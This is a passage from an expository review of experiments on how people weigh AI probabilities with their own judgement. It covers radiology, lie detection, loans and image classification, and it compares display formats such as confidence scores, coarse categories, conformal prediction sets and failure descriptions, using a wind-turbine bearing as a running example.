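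Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers used a panel of five experienced chest specialists as the standard. They counted an abnormality as present if the average probability the panel gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the panel. The panel could be wrong, but the main results held when the researchers defined the standard in other ways.

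The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its probabilities with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the algorithm's probabilities, the average gap between their answers and the algorithm's shrank by 18.3%, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

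The average effect was about zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists improved when the algorithm gave a probability close to 0% and got worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. They also improved on patients they had been unsure about and got worse on patients they had confidently judged to be healthy. Someone who followed the benchmark could not show this pattern, because extra information never makes their decisions worse on average.

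### Two errors in combining the evidence

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues gave each source of evidence a weight:

log-odds of final judgement = w<sub>A</sub> × (evidence from the algorithm) + w<sub>R</sub> × (log-odds of the radiologist's own judgement).

The algorithm's evidence is the amount by which its probability should change the log-odds. Someone who follows the benchmark has both weights equal to 1 and works out the algorithm's evidence correctly, taking into account what they have already seen.

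In the best-fitting version of the model, the weight was 0.88 on the radiologist's own judgement and only 0.26 on the algorithm. The corresponding estimate for the algorithm in 2023 was 0.29. An inspector with the 2026 weights would combine her own 70% with the algorithm's 80% to get 75%, whereas the benchmark for independent evidence gives 90%. If she started from 30%, she would reach 40% instead of the benchmark's 63%. She would then wrongly leave the bearing closed if both kinds of error were equally serious.

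Giving the algorithm's probability too little weight can't explain why radiologists sometimes did worse with it. A person who makes only this error adjusts their judgement in the right direction, but not far enough. Any decision they change because of the algorithm would also have changed under the benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a person always does at least as well with the algorithm as without it.

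The harm comes from the second error, treating dependent evidence as independent. The radiologist and the algorithm look at the same X-ray, so her own judgement already reflects much of what the algorithm reports. In the best-fitting model, radiologists ignore this overlap entirely.

Ignoring the overlap can push a person's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has an abnormality, and a radiologist gives 100 patients a 40% probability of having it because each has a faint shadow on the X-ray. The algorithm has detected the shadows too. It gives 60 of these patients a probability of 30%, and 18 of them have the abnormality. It gives the other 40 a higher probability, and 22 of them have it. For a patient with a shadow, 30% is low, so the radiologist should lower her estimate from 40% to 30%. But if she treats the algorithm's probability as new evidence, she compares it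 with the 10% rate among all patients and takes it as a sign of disease. With the weights from the experiment, she raises her estimate to about 50%.

The radiologists' answers showed this pattern. When the algorithm gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own probabilities on average, where the benchmark called for lowering them. The researchers also sorted the assessments by what ignoring the overlap would do:

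| If the radiologist ignores the overlap, she will | Share of assessments | Change in average error with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| move in the right direction, and not too far | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
| move in the right direction, but perhaps too far | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
| move in the wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points higher |

The gain in the first row nearly cancels out the losses in the other two, so the algorithm made little difference on average.

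The evidence for the overlap error is stronger than for any exact weight. Models that allowed for the overlap fitted much worse, but they gave the algorithm a weight of 0.25 or 0.53, depending on whether they also included the other abnormalities. All the estimated weights are well below 1. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. Individual radiologists also varied widely, and 48% of them improved on average when they had the algorithm.

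The two errors also partly offset each other. Suppose the inspector estimates 70%, the algorithm gives 80%, and the algorithm has already used everything she saw. The right answer is then 80%. Giving both estimates full weight as if they were independent produces 90%, while using the radiologists' weights produces 75%, which is closer. Training that only persuades people to trust an algorithm more could therefore make their judgements worse when the evidence overlaps. They would also need to learn what the algorithm has already taken into account.

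Agarwal and colleagues conclude, more radically, that the algorithm should decide many cases alone. They calculated whether a radiologist or the algorithm should decide each case of airspace opacity, given the cost of radiologists' time and how radiologists actually behave. Even when a missed diagnosis is extremely harmful, radiologists should decide only 51% of the cases, and most of those without seeing the algorithm's probability. If radiologists correctly combined that probability with their own judgement, many more cases would go to a radiologist who had the algorithm's help. The participants had seen 50 example patients with the algorithm's output before they began, so the calculation describes people who are new to the tool. Longer experience or better training might change the result.

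### Confident accusations of lying

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, December 2025) seems to show that people can go beyond giving an AI's verdict too little weight and wrongly reject it when it is confident that someone is lying. In the study, 373 people each judged whether ten short accounts of real-life events, such as an operation or a car accident, were truthful. They saw an AI lie detector's verdict next to each account, on a scale from certainly deceptive to certainly truthful, and answered on the same scale. The lie detector was fictitious. The researchers told half the participants that it was 89% accurate and the other half that it was 54% accurate, and its verdicts were right at those rates.

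The gap between the participants' answers and the AI's grew as the AI became more confident, especially when its verdict was "deceptive". The researchers had expected people to stay closer to the accurate model when it was confident. On a 100-point scale, the participants' final answers were on average 19 points nearer to "truthful" than the AI's when its verdict was "deceptive", and 5 points nearer to "deceptive" when its verdict was "truthful".

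Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people may overestimate their own ability to detect lies, and so regard a very confident model as overconfident. Participants who thought they outperformed the model departed further from its judgements, though the correlation was modest (0.34). The second draws on truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest unless they have a strong reason for suspicion. An AI's classification of a statement as false may not be a strong enough reason, particularly as wrongly calling someone a liar has negative social consequences.

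The social consequences of a false accusation are a fairly weak explanation. Participants were marking a position on a scale of likelihood, and serious consequences don't make a person more likely to be honest, though they are a good reason to demand a higher probability before accusing anyone. Participants also had nothing at stake and didn't know what would happen to anyone they accused. An assumption of honesty can't explain why they moved away from confident verdicts of "truthful" either.

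Much of the headline result may arise because people apply the same rule to every probability. A person with a slope of 0.5 reads 55% as 52% and 95% as 81%, so the gap grows from about 3 points to 14. The sliders also started at the midpoint, which may have kept answers closer to the middle. When the researchers measured the size of the gap regardless of direction, it still grew with confidence for verdicts of "deceptive", but not for verdicts of "truthful". It also didn't grow for the accurate model. The best-supported finding is therefore about verdicts of "deceptive". Nobody gave a judgement without the AI, so the researchers couldn't measure how far each verdict moved people.

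The researchers assigned the confidence scores at random, so verdicts with high scores were right no more often than verdicts with low ones. The best policy with the 89% accurate model was therefore to follow every verdict to the same degree.

By that standard, participants gave the accurate model too little weight. With its help, their answers had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the model alone. With the 54% accurate model, their AUC was 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the model alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

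### When people give too little weight, and when too much

In both the radiology and the deception experiments, people formed their own view and then moved only part of the way towards a more accurate algorithm. The reasons may differ. The radiologists' weight on their own judgement was slightly below 1, so they seem to have given the algorithm too little weight without giving their own evidence too much. In a fact-checking experiment, covered under news and statements, under-response was traced mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. Better information about the algorithm's accuracy addresses the underweighting, and feedback on people's own accuracy addresses the overconfidence.

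People are more likely to give an algorithm's probability too much weight when the algorithm repeats what they already know, or when its confidence is inflated and they haven't yet learned to discount it. Choosing to consult an algorithm may also lead people to give it more weight. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who asked to see a lie detector's verdicts followed its accusations more often than people who saw them automatically. But those who asked may already have been more willing to trust the detector or to accuse someone.

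A person can give an algorithm too little weight in general and still make a mistake by following it. For example, an inspector who weighs evidence as the radiologists did might estimate a 45% chance that a sound bearing is faulty. After seeing the algorithm's estimate of 80%, she raises hers to 55% and opens the bearing unnecessarily. She gives the algorithm about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would justify, yet anyone looking only at the outcome would record over-reliance. For the same reason, the finding that wrong advice misled pathologists classifying liver cancers doesn't by itself show that they trusted the model too much.

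To predict how a particular group of inspectors will weigh a new algorithm, an operator needs four things for each bearing in a pilot study: the inspector's own probability, the algorithm's probability, the inspector's final probability, and what the crew found on opening the bearing. Suppose the starting odds were even, and look at the bearings that inspectors put near 70% and the algorithm near 80%. If 90% of them turn out to be damaged, the two estimates are close to independent, and the inspectors' final probability should be higher than both. If 80% are damaged, the inspectors' view adds nothing in those cases. Asking for an inspector's own probability immediately before showing her the algorithm's may tie her to her first answer, so it is safer to collect her initial and final probabilities in separate sessions, as the radiology experiment did, two weeks apart.

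## Choosing the form in which the probability is shown

Once the operator has checked the algorithm's probabilities, someone has to decide how they appear on the inspector's screen. To compare the options on one case, suppose the algorithm now distinguishes four conditions: sound, pitted (small craters in the metal), cracked and corroded. For one photograph it gives pitted 50%, cracked 25%, sound 20% and corroded 5%, so the chance of some kind of damage is still 80%. The same output can appear in five forms:

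| Form | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|
| Bare label | Damaged |
| Label with a percentage | Damaged, 80% |
| Probabilities for every class | Pitted 50%, cracked 25%, sound 20%, corroded 5% |
| Coarse category | Chance of damage above 20% |
| Prediction set | Pitted, cracked or sound |

A form that shows less information than the probabilities for every class can sometimes lead to better decisions, because inspectors misread probabilities, give them too little weight and count the same evidence twice. An inspector who combined evidence perfectly would want the probabilities for every class, since she could work out the other forms from them.

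### A bare label

A label is quick to read and requires no understanding of probability. It's enough when the inspector has no evidence of her own, her only choice is whether to open the bearing, and the threshold for the label takes into account how bad it would be to open a sound bearing or leave a faulty one closed. A percentage couldn't change the right decision then. But if she has heard the turbine running, she needs to know how strong the algorithm's evidence is to weigh it against what she heard.

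People often reject good answers when they see only the answer and the algorithm's overall record. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of a set of difficult questions right on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answers. The researchers had told them that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%. If it did as well on these questions, accepting every answer would have improved their score by about three times as much. Adding explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate (48.8%).

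### A percentage next to the label

A percentage should help people decide which of a model's labels to doubt. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy ran an early test of this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, and could then replace it with the model's. Half of them also saw the model's confidence, worded as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. The confidence scores were well calibrated, and the researchers chose the cases so that every level of confidence from 50% to 100% came up equally often.

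Participants who saw the model's confidence scores trusted it more when the scores were high. Participants without scores switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. Those with scores switched much more often when confidence was above 80%, but below that level the two groups differed little. The scores had the same effect on participants who had to decide, without seeing the model's prediction, whether to hand a case over to it.

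The final answers of people who saw scores were not significantly more or less accurate than those of people who didn't. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. Both groups had the model's help, so the comparison tests the value of the score, not of the model. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Zhang and colleagues suggest why better-placed trust did not improve participants' decisions. When the model was confident, participants mostly agreed with it already, so there were few answers to change. When it was unsure, the cases were hard for people too, and their own answers were still less accurate than the model's. For example, an inspector who is right on only 52% of the photographs that a model labels with 55% confidence would gain nothing by replacing its labels with her own. The researchers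 tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status from the model, but this reduced the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it gave those participants little advantage.

More recent work suggests that even trust doesn't always follow the score. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence changed what people believed about an AI's answers, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. An inspector who has seen several labels at 90% turn out wrong may therefore discount the next one, even if the scores passed a calibration check.

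Showing confidence can also make decisions worse. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports two experiments in which 135 people in total each sorted 192 distorted images into 16 classes, such as bear, bottle and truck. For each image, participants answered, saw a classifier's advice, answered again and then learned the right answer. One experiment highlighted only the classifier's top choice. The other coloured all 16 classes green, with darker shades for higher probabilities. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers.

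| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate | No significant difference | 41% higher |
| More accurate than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These effects are modest. If 70% of final answers were right without the shades, adding the shades would reduce accuracy to about 64% with the worst classifier and raise it to about 73% with the best. With all three classifiers, participants' final answers were still more accurate on average than their first ones.

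The least accurate classifier also had the worst calibration, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that its misleading scores caused the harm. They couldn't separate the effects of accuracy and calibration, because the two varied together. The shades also gave people more classes to switch to, so people who changed their answer weren't always following the classifier's top choice. The experiments are a good reason to check a weak classifier's calibration before displaying its confidence, but they don't show that its confidence should never be displayed.

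### Probabilities for every class

The shaded display in those experiments showed the probability of every class only as a colour. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared numerical probabilities with other forms of support. The 302 participants, mostly qualified or trainee dermatologists, diagnosed images of pigmented skin lesions as one of seven conditions, three of them malignant. They diagnosed each image first without support and then with one form of it.

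Showing participants the probabilities of all seven conditions raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Showing only the probability that the lesion was malignant didn't improve accuracy, and neither did showing similar past images with known diagnoses. A second look at the image can't explain the gain, since participants also looked twice with the other forms of support. The longer list didn't slow them down much either. They spent an average of 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, 5.2 seconds with the malignancy probability and 16.5 seconds with the similar images.

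The malignancy probability likely failed because it didn't match the task. A doctor who knows that a lesion is 84% likely to be malignant still doesn't know which of the three malignant conditions it is. The researchers suggest that the single number may still help with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

The same applies to the bearing. "Damaged, 80%" is enough to decide whether to open it, but the operator may also need to decide whether to stop the turbine today, which is worthwhile only if the bearing is cracked. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs €5,000 and running with a cracked bearing costs €30,000. Stopping is then the better choice if the chance of a crack is above 5,000 / 35,000, or 14%, and here it is 25%. An operator who saw only "pitted", the most likely condition, would leave the turbine running.

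The full list also shows people the probability the algorithm gave their own answer. An inspector who suspects a crack and sees only the top answer, "pitted", can't tell whether the algorithm gave a crack 25% or 1%. When participants in the skin study disagreed with the network's top choice, they typically kept their own diagnosis only if the network ranked it second or third.

A persuasive display can mislead people when its probabilities are wrong. Tschandl and colleagues altered some of the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis. Among the 155 participants in this part of the study, the median change in accuracy went from a gain of 9.5 percentage points to a loss of 6.3. Participants at every level of experience were vulnerable. With the unaltered probabilities, the least experienced benefited most, and experts who were already confident in their diagnosis gained nothing.

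### A few coarse categories

Many organisations replace probabilities with bands such as low, medium and high risk. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, argue that showing two categories can lead to better decisions than showing the full probability if the designer puts the threshold in the right place. The user knows the threshold and sees only whether the case is above or below it.

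To see how removing information can help, suppose that half of all bearings are damaged, both kinds of error are equally serious, and the algorithm has already used everything the inspector can see. She should open every bearing that the algorithm puts above 50%. But like the radiologists in the previous section, she treats her own view as independent evidence. If her estimate is 30% and the algorithm's is 60%, she multiplies the odds, 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64, and gets a probability of 39%. She therefore leaves closed a bearing she should open.

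Now the screen shows only "above 50%", and she knows that 80% of the bearings with this message are damaged. She multiplies the odds of 0.43 by 4, gets odds of 1.72, or a probability of 63%, and opens the bearing. The message groups this bearing, which she would otherwise have wrongly left closed, with others whose damage is more certain.

Grouping can also cause mistakes. If her own estimate is 10% and the algorithm's is 95%, seeing the exact number would raise her estimate to 68%, and she would open the bearing. The message "above 50%" would raise it only to 31%, and she would leave the bearing closed. Grouping is worthwhile if it corrects more decisions than it spoils, which depends on how often each combination of estimates occurs.

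Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best single threshold is approximately the one at which someone relying only on the algorithm would act. This is 50% when the errors are equally serious, and 20% for the operator whose missed faults cost four times as much as needless visits. The proof holds whatever bias people have, as long as a higher score always makes them more willing to act. It also assumes that a small shift in the threshold hardly changes when people follow the message, and that the cases in which they follow it resemble those in which they don't.

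That last condition holds automatically if the algorithm has all the information the person has. The general theory doesn't assume this, but it is true in the experiment, and coarsening is harder to justify when it isn't. Suppose the inspector's 30% comes from listening to the turbine, which the algorithm can't do. Combining the evidence correctly gives 34% for a bearing that the algorithm puts at 55%, and 89% for one it puts at 95%, so she should leave the first closed and open the second. If the screen shows only "above 50%" for both, she can't tell them apart.

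For the experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each decided on 50 real past applications, ten with each display, and earned a bonus for approving loans that borrowers had repaid on time and denying the others. The algorithm had access to everything the specialists saw on the application form.

| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
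| No algorithm | 68% |
| Full score from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

In a preregistered comparison, the threshold of 50, which the theory had predicted would be best, beat the full score by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 7). Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the yes-or-no message than with the full score. The thresholds of 30 and 70 brought no clear benefit, so an organisation can't expect the same gain from bands chosen only because they look neat.

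The algorithm alone would have been right 82% of the time, and so would the specialists if they had always followed the message at 50. But they overruled it so often that their accuracy was 8 percentage points lower. When they later picked their own display, 69 of the 149 chose the full score, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no algorithm.

The benefit of a coarser display may not carry over to other tasks. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that it had no advantage over the full probability in a fact-checking experiment (covered under news and statements). Words such as "probably" are also coarse categories, usually without a stated threshold. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes research in which hedged wording made people less willing to accept answers but no more accurate.

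### A set that usually contains the truth

A prediction set lists the answers that remain plausible and leaves out the rest. The method for making one with a stated success rate is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). Hullman and colleagues describe the common version, split conformal prediction. For the bearing and a success rate of 90%, it works as follows:

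1. The developer sets aside 99 bearings that the algorithm didn't train on and whose true condition is known.
2. For each one, the developer calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the algorithm gave to the true condition. A cracked bearing to which the algorithm gave a 70% chance of a crack scores 0.30. High scores mean that the algorithm found the truth surprising.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 90th lowest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.82.
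4. For a new bearing, the set includes every condition whose score would be 0.82 or less, which means every condition with a probability of at least 18%.

The example bearing therefore gets the set "pitted, cracked or sound", which excludes "corroded", at 5%. In general, with n bearings set aside and an accepted error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

If the new bearing comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the true condition. This guarantee holds even if the algorithm's probabilities are not calibrated. If they are poor, the sets still contain the true condition just as often, but they become too long to be useful.

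A higher success rate also makes the sets larger. At 80%, the cut-off would be the 80th lowest score. If that were 0.77, the set for the example bearing would shrink to "pitted or cracked". *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) points out that at 100%, every set would contain every possible answer.

The guarantee holds on average over all cases, but the sets can be right much more or less often for some kinds of case. If half the photographs are clear and half are blurred, the sets might contain the correct label for 98% of the clear ones and 82% of the blurred ones, which averages 90%. If the turbines or the camera change, the guarantee may no longer hold even on average.

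Hullman and colleagues call it a mistake to read the guarantee as a statement about a single case, though it is easy to do. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* contains an example of this reading, in which a set of two diseases at the 95% level means that the patient has one of them with 95% probability. For the example bearing, the algorithm's own probabilities for the three conditions add up to 95%, although the method's success rate is 90%.

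Sets do have practical advantages. They give a busy doctor or inspector a short list of possibilities to check, and a longer list is a sign that the case is hard. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested the second advantage in a preregistered randomised trial. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. Fixed-size sets are common in practice. One skin cancer study listed in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024), for example, always showed the top three diagnoses. The trial supports varying the list's length with the difficulty of the case, but it compared sets only with other sets, so it doesn't show that a set works better than a percentage.

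Hullman and colleagues object mainly that a set doesn't show which of its members is more likely, so the best way to use it is undefined. For example, the algorithm might give a second bearing a 60% chance of being sound, 20% of being pitted, 18% of being cracked and 2% of being corroded. This bearing gets the same set as the first, "pitted, cracked or sound", but its chance of damage is 40% instead of 80%. If opening a sound bearing is as serious an error as leaving a damaged one, the inspector should open the first bearing and leave the second, but she can't tell from the sets which is which.

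Hullman and colleagues report, from other recent work, that sets are ideal for a decision maker who wants to limit the worst possible outcome. But this is often an expensive way to run a wind farm. Suppose a needless visit costs €10,000, a missed fault costs €20,000, and the set for a bearing is "sound or pitted". Waiting could lose €20,000 and opening the bearing at most €10,000, so a cautious operator opens it. If the probabilities are 80% sound and 20% pitted, opening it has an expected loss of €8,000 and waiting only €4,000. Printing the probabilities next to the members of the set would solve this problem, but the operator would then need calibrated probabilities again.

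### Changing the number to change the decision

All five forms can show the algorithm's actual estimate. Another proposal keeps the percentage form but changes the number to offset a known error in how people read it. In Xu and Dean's example from the previous section, a loan manager reads 80% as 67%, so the algorithm shows him 94%, which he reads as 80%.

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used thousands of past interactions to train a model of how people respond to advice, then used that model to choose the confidence to display. They found that showing an AI as more confident than it was could improve results, measured by the accuracy and confidence of people's final answers. They tested the approach with hundreds of participants on four tasks using images, text and tables.

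This seems to contradict the experiment by Li and colleagues, where inflated confidence reduced the benefit of the AI's advice. But only Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted the change to people's observed behaviour. Inflating confidence can help people who rely too little on good advice, but it harms those who already follow the advice too readily.

One objection to altering the probability is that the user sees a false number. If the threshold for opening a bearing is 90% and the algorithm's probability is 80%, the bearing should stay closed, but an inspector who takes the displayed 94% at face value will open it. Dreyfuss and Hoong reject such methods partly because earlier research found that manipulation erodes trust. Their yes-or-no message withholds information but is true.

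Xu and Dean also raise the problem of "accountability laundering", in which a designer secretly steers decisions while the person who appears to make them remains responsible for the results. For instance, a lender could shift the displayed scores until its loan managers approved the loans it wanted, and the managers would still have to answer for any that failed.

The method may also stop working once people learn about it. If the loan manager finds out that 94% stands for 80%, he can convert it back to 80%, which he still reads as 67%. Xu and Dean analyse a harder case, in which a judge wants more lenient decisions than the algorithm is designed to produce. The algorithm makes its recommendations harsher to compensate, the judge works out the true values and applies his own leniency again, and the algorithm makes the recommendations harsher still. After many rounds, the algorithm recommends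 the harshest outcome for nearly everyone, the judge chooses the most lenient one for nearly everyone, and the recommendations give him almost no information. This result depends on the judge wanting different decisions from those the algorithm is designed to produce. A manager who only misreads numbers wants the same decisions, so he might accept the adjustment if someone explained it.

People can learn to discount an inflated number even without an explanation. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, participants with an overconfident AI largely corrected for its confidence within 50 trials when they received immediate feedback. An operator who displays an 80% probability as 94% would therefore have to keep measuring how each inspector reads the display. It would need readjusting soonest for inspectors who regularly find out what was inside the bearings.

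## Telling people where the algorithm fails: reviews, satellite images and birds

A developer who tests an algorithm on many cases may find that most of its mistakes are of one or two kinds. A bearing classifier might be right on 95% of ordinary photographs but on only 40% of those with water on the lens. The developer can tell inspectors this in one sentence, even if the algorithm has no trustworthy probability for each case. Cabrera and colleagues tested messages of this kind, which are called behaviour descriptions.

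### Three tasks and a simulated AI

The researchers recruited 225 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and assigned each to one task and one condition, with 25 people per combination. Everyone classified 30 cases. Some had no help, some saw an AI's suggested label for each case, and some saw those labels and also a behaviour description whenever a case belonged to one of two groups on which the AI did badly.

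The AI was not a working model. The researchers fixed its answers in advance so that every participant met the same number of errors:

| Task | AI right on 19 of 20 | AI right on 2 of 5 | AI right on 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, genuine or fake | Reviews in general | Under 50 words | More than 3 exclamation marks |
| Satellite images, 10 classes | Images in general | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
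| Birds, 10 species | Birds in general | Cactus and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The AI was right on 22 of the 30 cases, or 73%, although the researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate. They wanted participants to think the AI was worth using, and a test in which it really was 90% accurate but still did poorly on two groups of cases would have taken too long.

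After excluding 16 people who failed an attention check or scored below 10%, the researchers compared accuracy across the three conditions:

| Task | All 30 cases | The 20 general cases | The two weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Descriptions beat no AI | AI beat no AI, with or without descriptions | No significant differences |
| Satellite images | No significant differences | AI beat no AI, with or without descriptions | No significant differences |
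| Birds | Descriptions beat no AI | AI beat no AI, with or without descriptions | Woodpeckers: the plain AI did worse than both other conditions |

People with descriptions achieved complementarity only in the bird task, where they scored higher on average than both the AI and the people working alone. In the review task they stayed below the AI's 73%. People classifying satellite images were already right about 90% of the time without help, so an AI that was right on 73% of cases could help them little, and they corrected its errors without being warned about them.

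Participants given descriptions did not trust the AI more, find it more helpful or feel more inclined to use it again, although the researchers had predicted that they would. Ratings were favourable in both AI conditions, even in the bird task, where the two groups treated the woodpeckers very differently.

### How much the descriptions added

Both significant overall gains were over people working alone. On all 30 cases together, the difference between using the AI with descriptions and using it without them was not significant in any task. A developer who already has an AI therefore can't conclude from these results that adding descriptions would help.

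In the review task, people with descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people without AI (95% confidence interval 6 to 22). Their gain was about 21 points on the 20 general reviews, which made up two thirds of the cases, so those reviews account for the whole overall gain. People with the plain AI gained about 14 points on the general reviews, which contributed about 9 points to their overall result. The descriptions may have added the other 5, but the two AI groups did not differ significantly on the general reviews.

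Cabrera and colleagues nevertheless regard greater reliance on the AI in the general cases as the more consistent benefit of descriptions. They think this happens because an AI seems more dependable when its errors fall into known groups. That reaction is logical, because an AI that is 90% accurate overall and much worse on two kinds of case must be more than 90% accurate on the rest. But the difference is so uncertain that the experiment supports their idea only weakly.

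The woodpecker task gives the clearest evidence for describing where an AI fails. Participants could tell the two species apart on their own, but those who saw only the AI's label often accepted it when it was wrong. That was reasonable for anyone less than 90% sure of the bird, because the researchers had said the AI was 90% accurate. A warning brought accuracy back to about the level of people without AI, so its benefit was to prevent harm the AI had caused.

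People also readily accepted wrong answers in a more recent experiment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looks at 122 items on which a model had low confidence. Participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The model's help raised their accuracy by 17 points on the items it got right and made no significant difference on the others.

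How much a warning helps in real use also depends on how often people need it. In the experiment, a third of the cases came from the weak groups. If the AI's accuracy within each group stayed the same, it would be right 90% of the time overall only if about one case in 13 came from the weak groups. If people reversed every label the AI gave in those groups, as the next part explains, their accuracy would rise from 73% to 87% with the experiment's mix of cases, but only from 90% to 93% with the other mix.

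### What to do with "20% accurate"

The review task has only two possible answers, so if the label "genuine" is wrong 80% of the time, a user can reverse it to "fake" and be right 80% of the time. A label in such a task is useless only when it is 50% accurate.

A user's own opinion should rarely change the decision to reverse the label. Participants working alone were right on 56% of the reviews. Suppose one of them thinks a review is genuine, the AI also labels it genuine, and the description gives the AI's accuracy on such reviews as 20%. The reversed label gives odds of 4 to 1 that the review is fake, while the participant's opinion gives odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27 to 1, that it is genuine. If the two opinions are independent, dividing 4 by 1.27 gives odds of about 3.1 to 1, or a 76% chance, that the review is fake. Only someone who is right on more than 80% of such reviews should trust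 their own reading over the reversed label.

Someone who accepted every label that came without a description and reversed every label that came with one would get 19 of the 20 general reviews right, 3 of the 5 short ones and 4 of the 5 with many exclamation marks. They would score 26 out of 30, or 87%, without reading the reviews. The participants with descriptions averaged about 70%.

With ten classes, the same figure is much less useful. If a label is 20% accurate, the other nine classes share the remaining 80%, so picking one of them at random is right about 9% of the time. A user who knows nothing about birds should therefore keep the label, even though it is probably wrong. The description helps such a user only if it names the classes that the AI mixes up. For tasks with many classes, Cabrera and colleagues used descriptions such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the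 time". Anyone can then change "red-headed" to "red-bellied" and be right four times out of five. A user who knows birds can also look at the photograph again with only two species to consider.

Cabrera and colleagues think the people judging reviews did not improve on the weak groups because the descriptions told them that the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. Logically, that was enough information, since there was only one other answer. If their accuracy on these reviews alone had been near 56% and they had reversed every AI label in the group with many exclamation marks, their accuracy on that group would have risen to about 80%, which the experiment could have detected. It could have missed a gain of 10 points, because each participant saw only five reviews of each kind.

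More likely, people treated "20% accurate" as "useless" and fell back on their own judgement. This would explain why their accuracy on those reviews was about the same as without AI. It also fits the experiment by Li and Steyvers, in which nearly half of the people given a reversed confidence signal ended up ignoring it. A description could save users from having to reverse the label themselves, such as "Reviews like this that the AI labels genuine are fake 80% of the time." One variation that Cabrera and colleagues list for possible future experiments is suggesting an alternative label.

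Practice may also help. In an exploratory analysis, people who judged reviews with descriptions became more accurate by about 0.6 percentage points per case, or 18 points over the session. They started level with people who had the AI without descriptions and pulled ahead later. In the bird task, people with descriptions were ahead from the start.

### Writing a warning or fixing the algorithm

Cabrera and colleagues followed three rules when they wrote their descriptions, all based on earlier research. A description should be:

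- actionable, so that people know whether to override the AI and what to answer instead
- simple, because people work better with an AI whose errors are easy to define, and extra detail about a model can make its errors harder to spot
- significant, meaning limited to failures that are common or serious, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time

The rules can conflict. "The AI is unreliable on blurred photographs" is simple but doesn't give an inspector an alternative answer. A list of every pair of conditions that the algorithm confuses, with how often it confuses them, would be more actionable but much harder to remember.

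Cabrera and colleagues argue that modern models are hard to repair selectively, even when developers know about a failure. Practitioners in earlier interviews reported that fixing one problem often caused failures elsewhere, and some avoided updates for this reason. A repair may also need a lot of new training data, some of which is hard to collect, such as recordings of rare accents. Until the model is repaired, a description of the failure can protect users. After an update, a new description can also correct habits that people formed with the old version.

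This is a good defence for many failures, but not for the ones in the review task. A developer who knows that the AI is right on only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks could fix this without retraining it. After confirming the 20% on new reviews, the developer could add a line of code that reverses the AI's label for such reviews. This would make it right on 80% of them and leave its other labels unchanged. The same fix would work for two classes that the AI swaps four times out of five.

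Describing where an algorithm fails is more useful when its errors have no simple correction. If a classifier that labels bearings "damaged" or "sound" is right on 60% of wet photographs, reversing its labels would lower its accuracy to 40%. An inspector who is right on 75% of those photographs should use her own judgement there, but one who is right on 50% should still follow the algorithm. The right response to a warning depends on the user's accuracy on that kind of case as well as the algorithm's.

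### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

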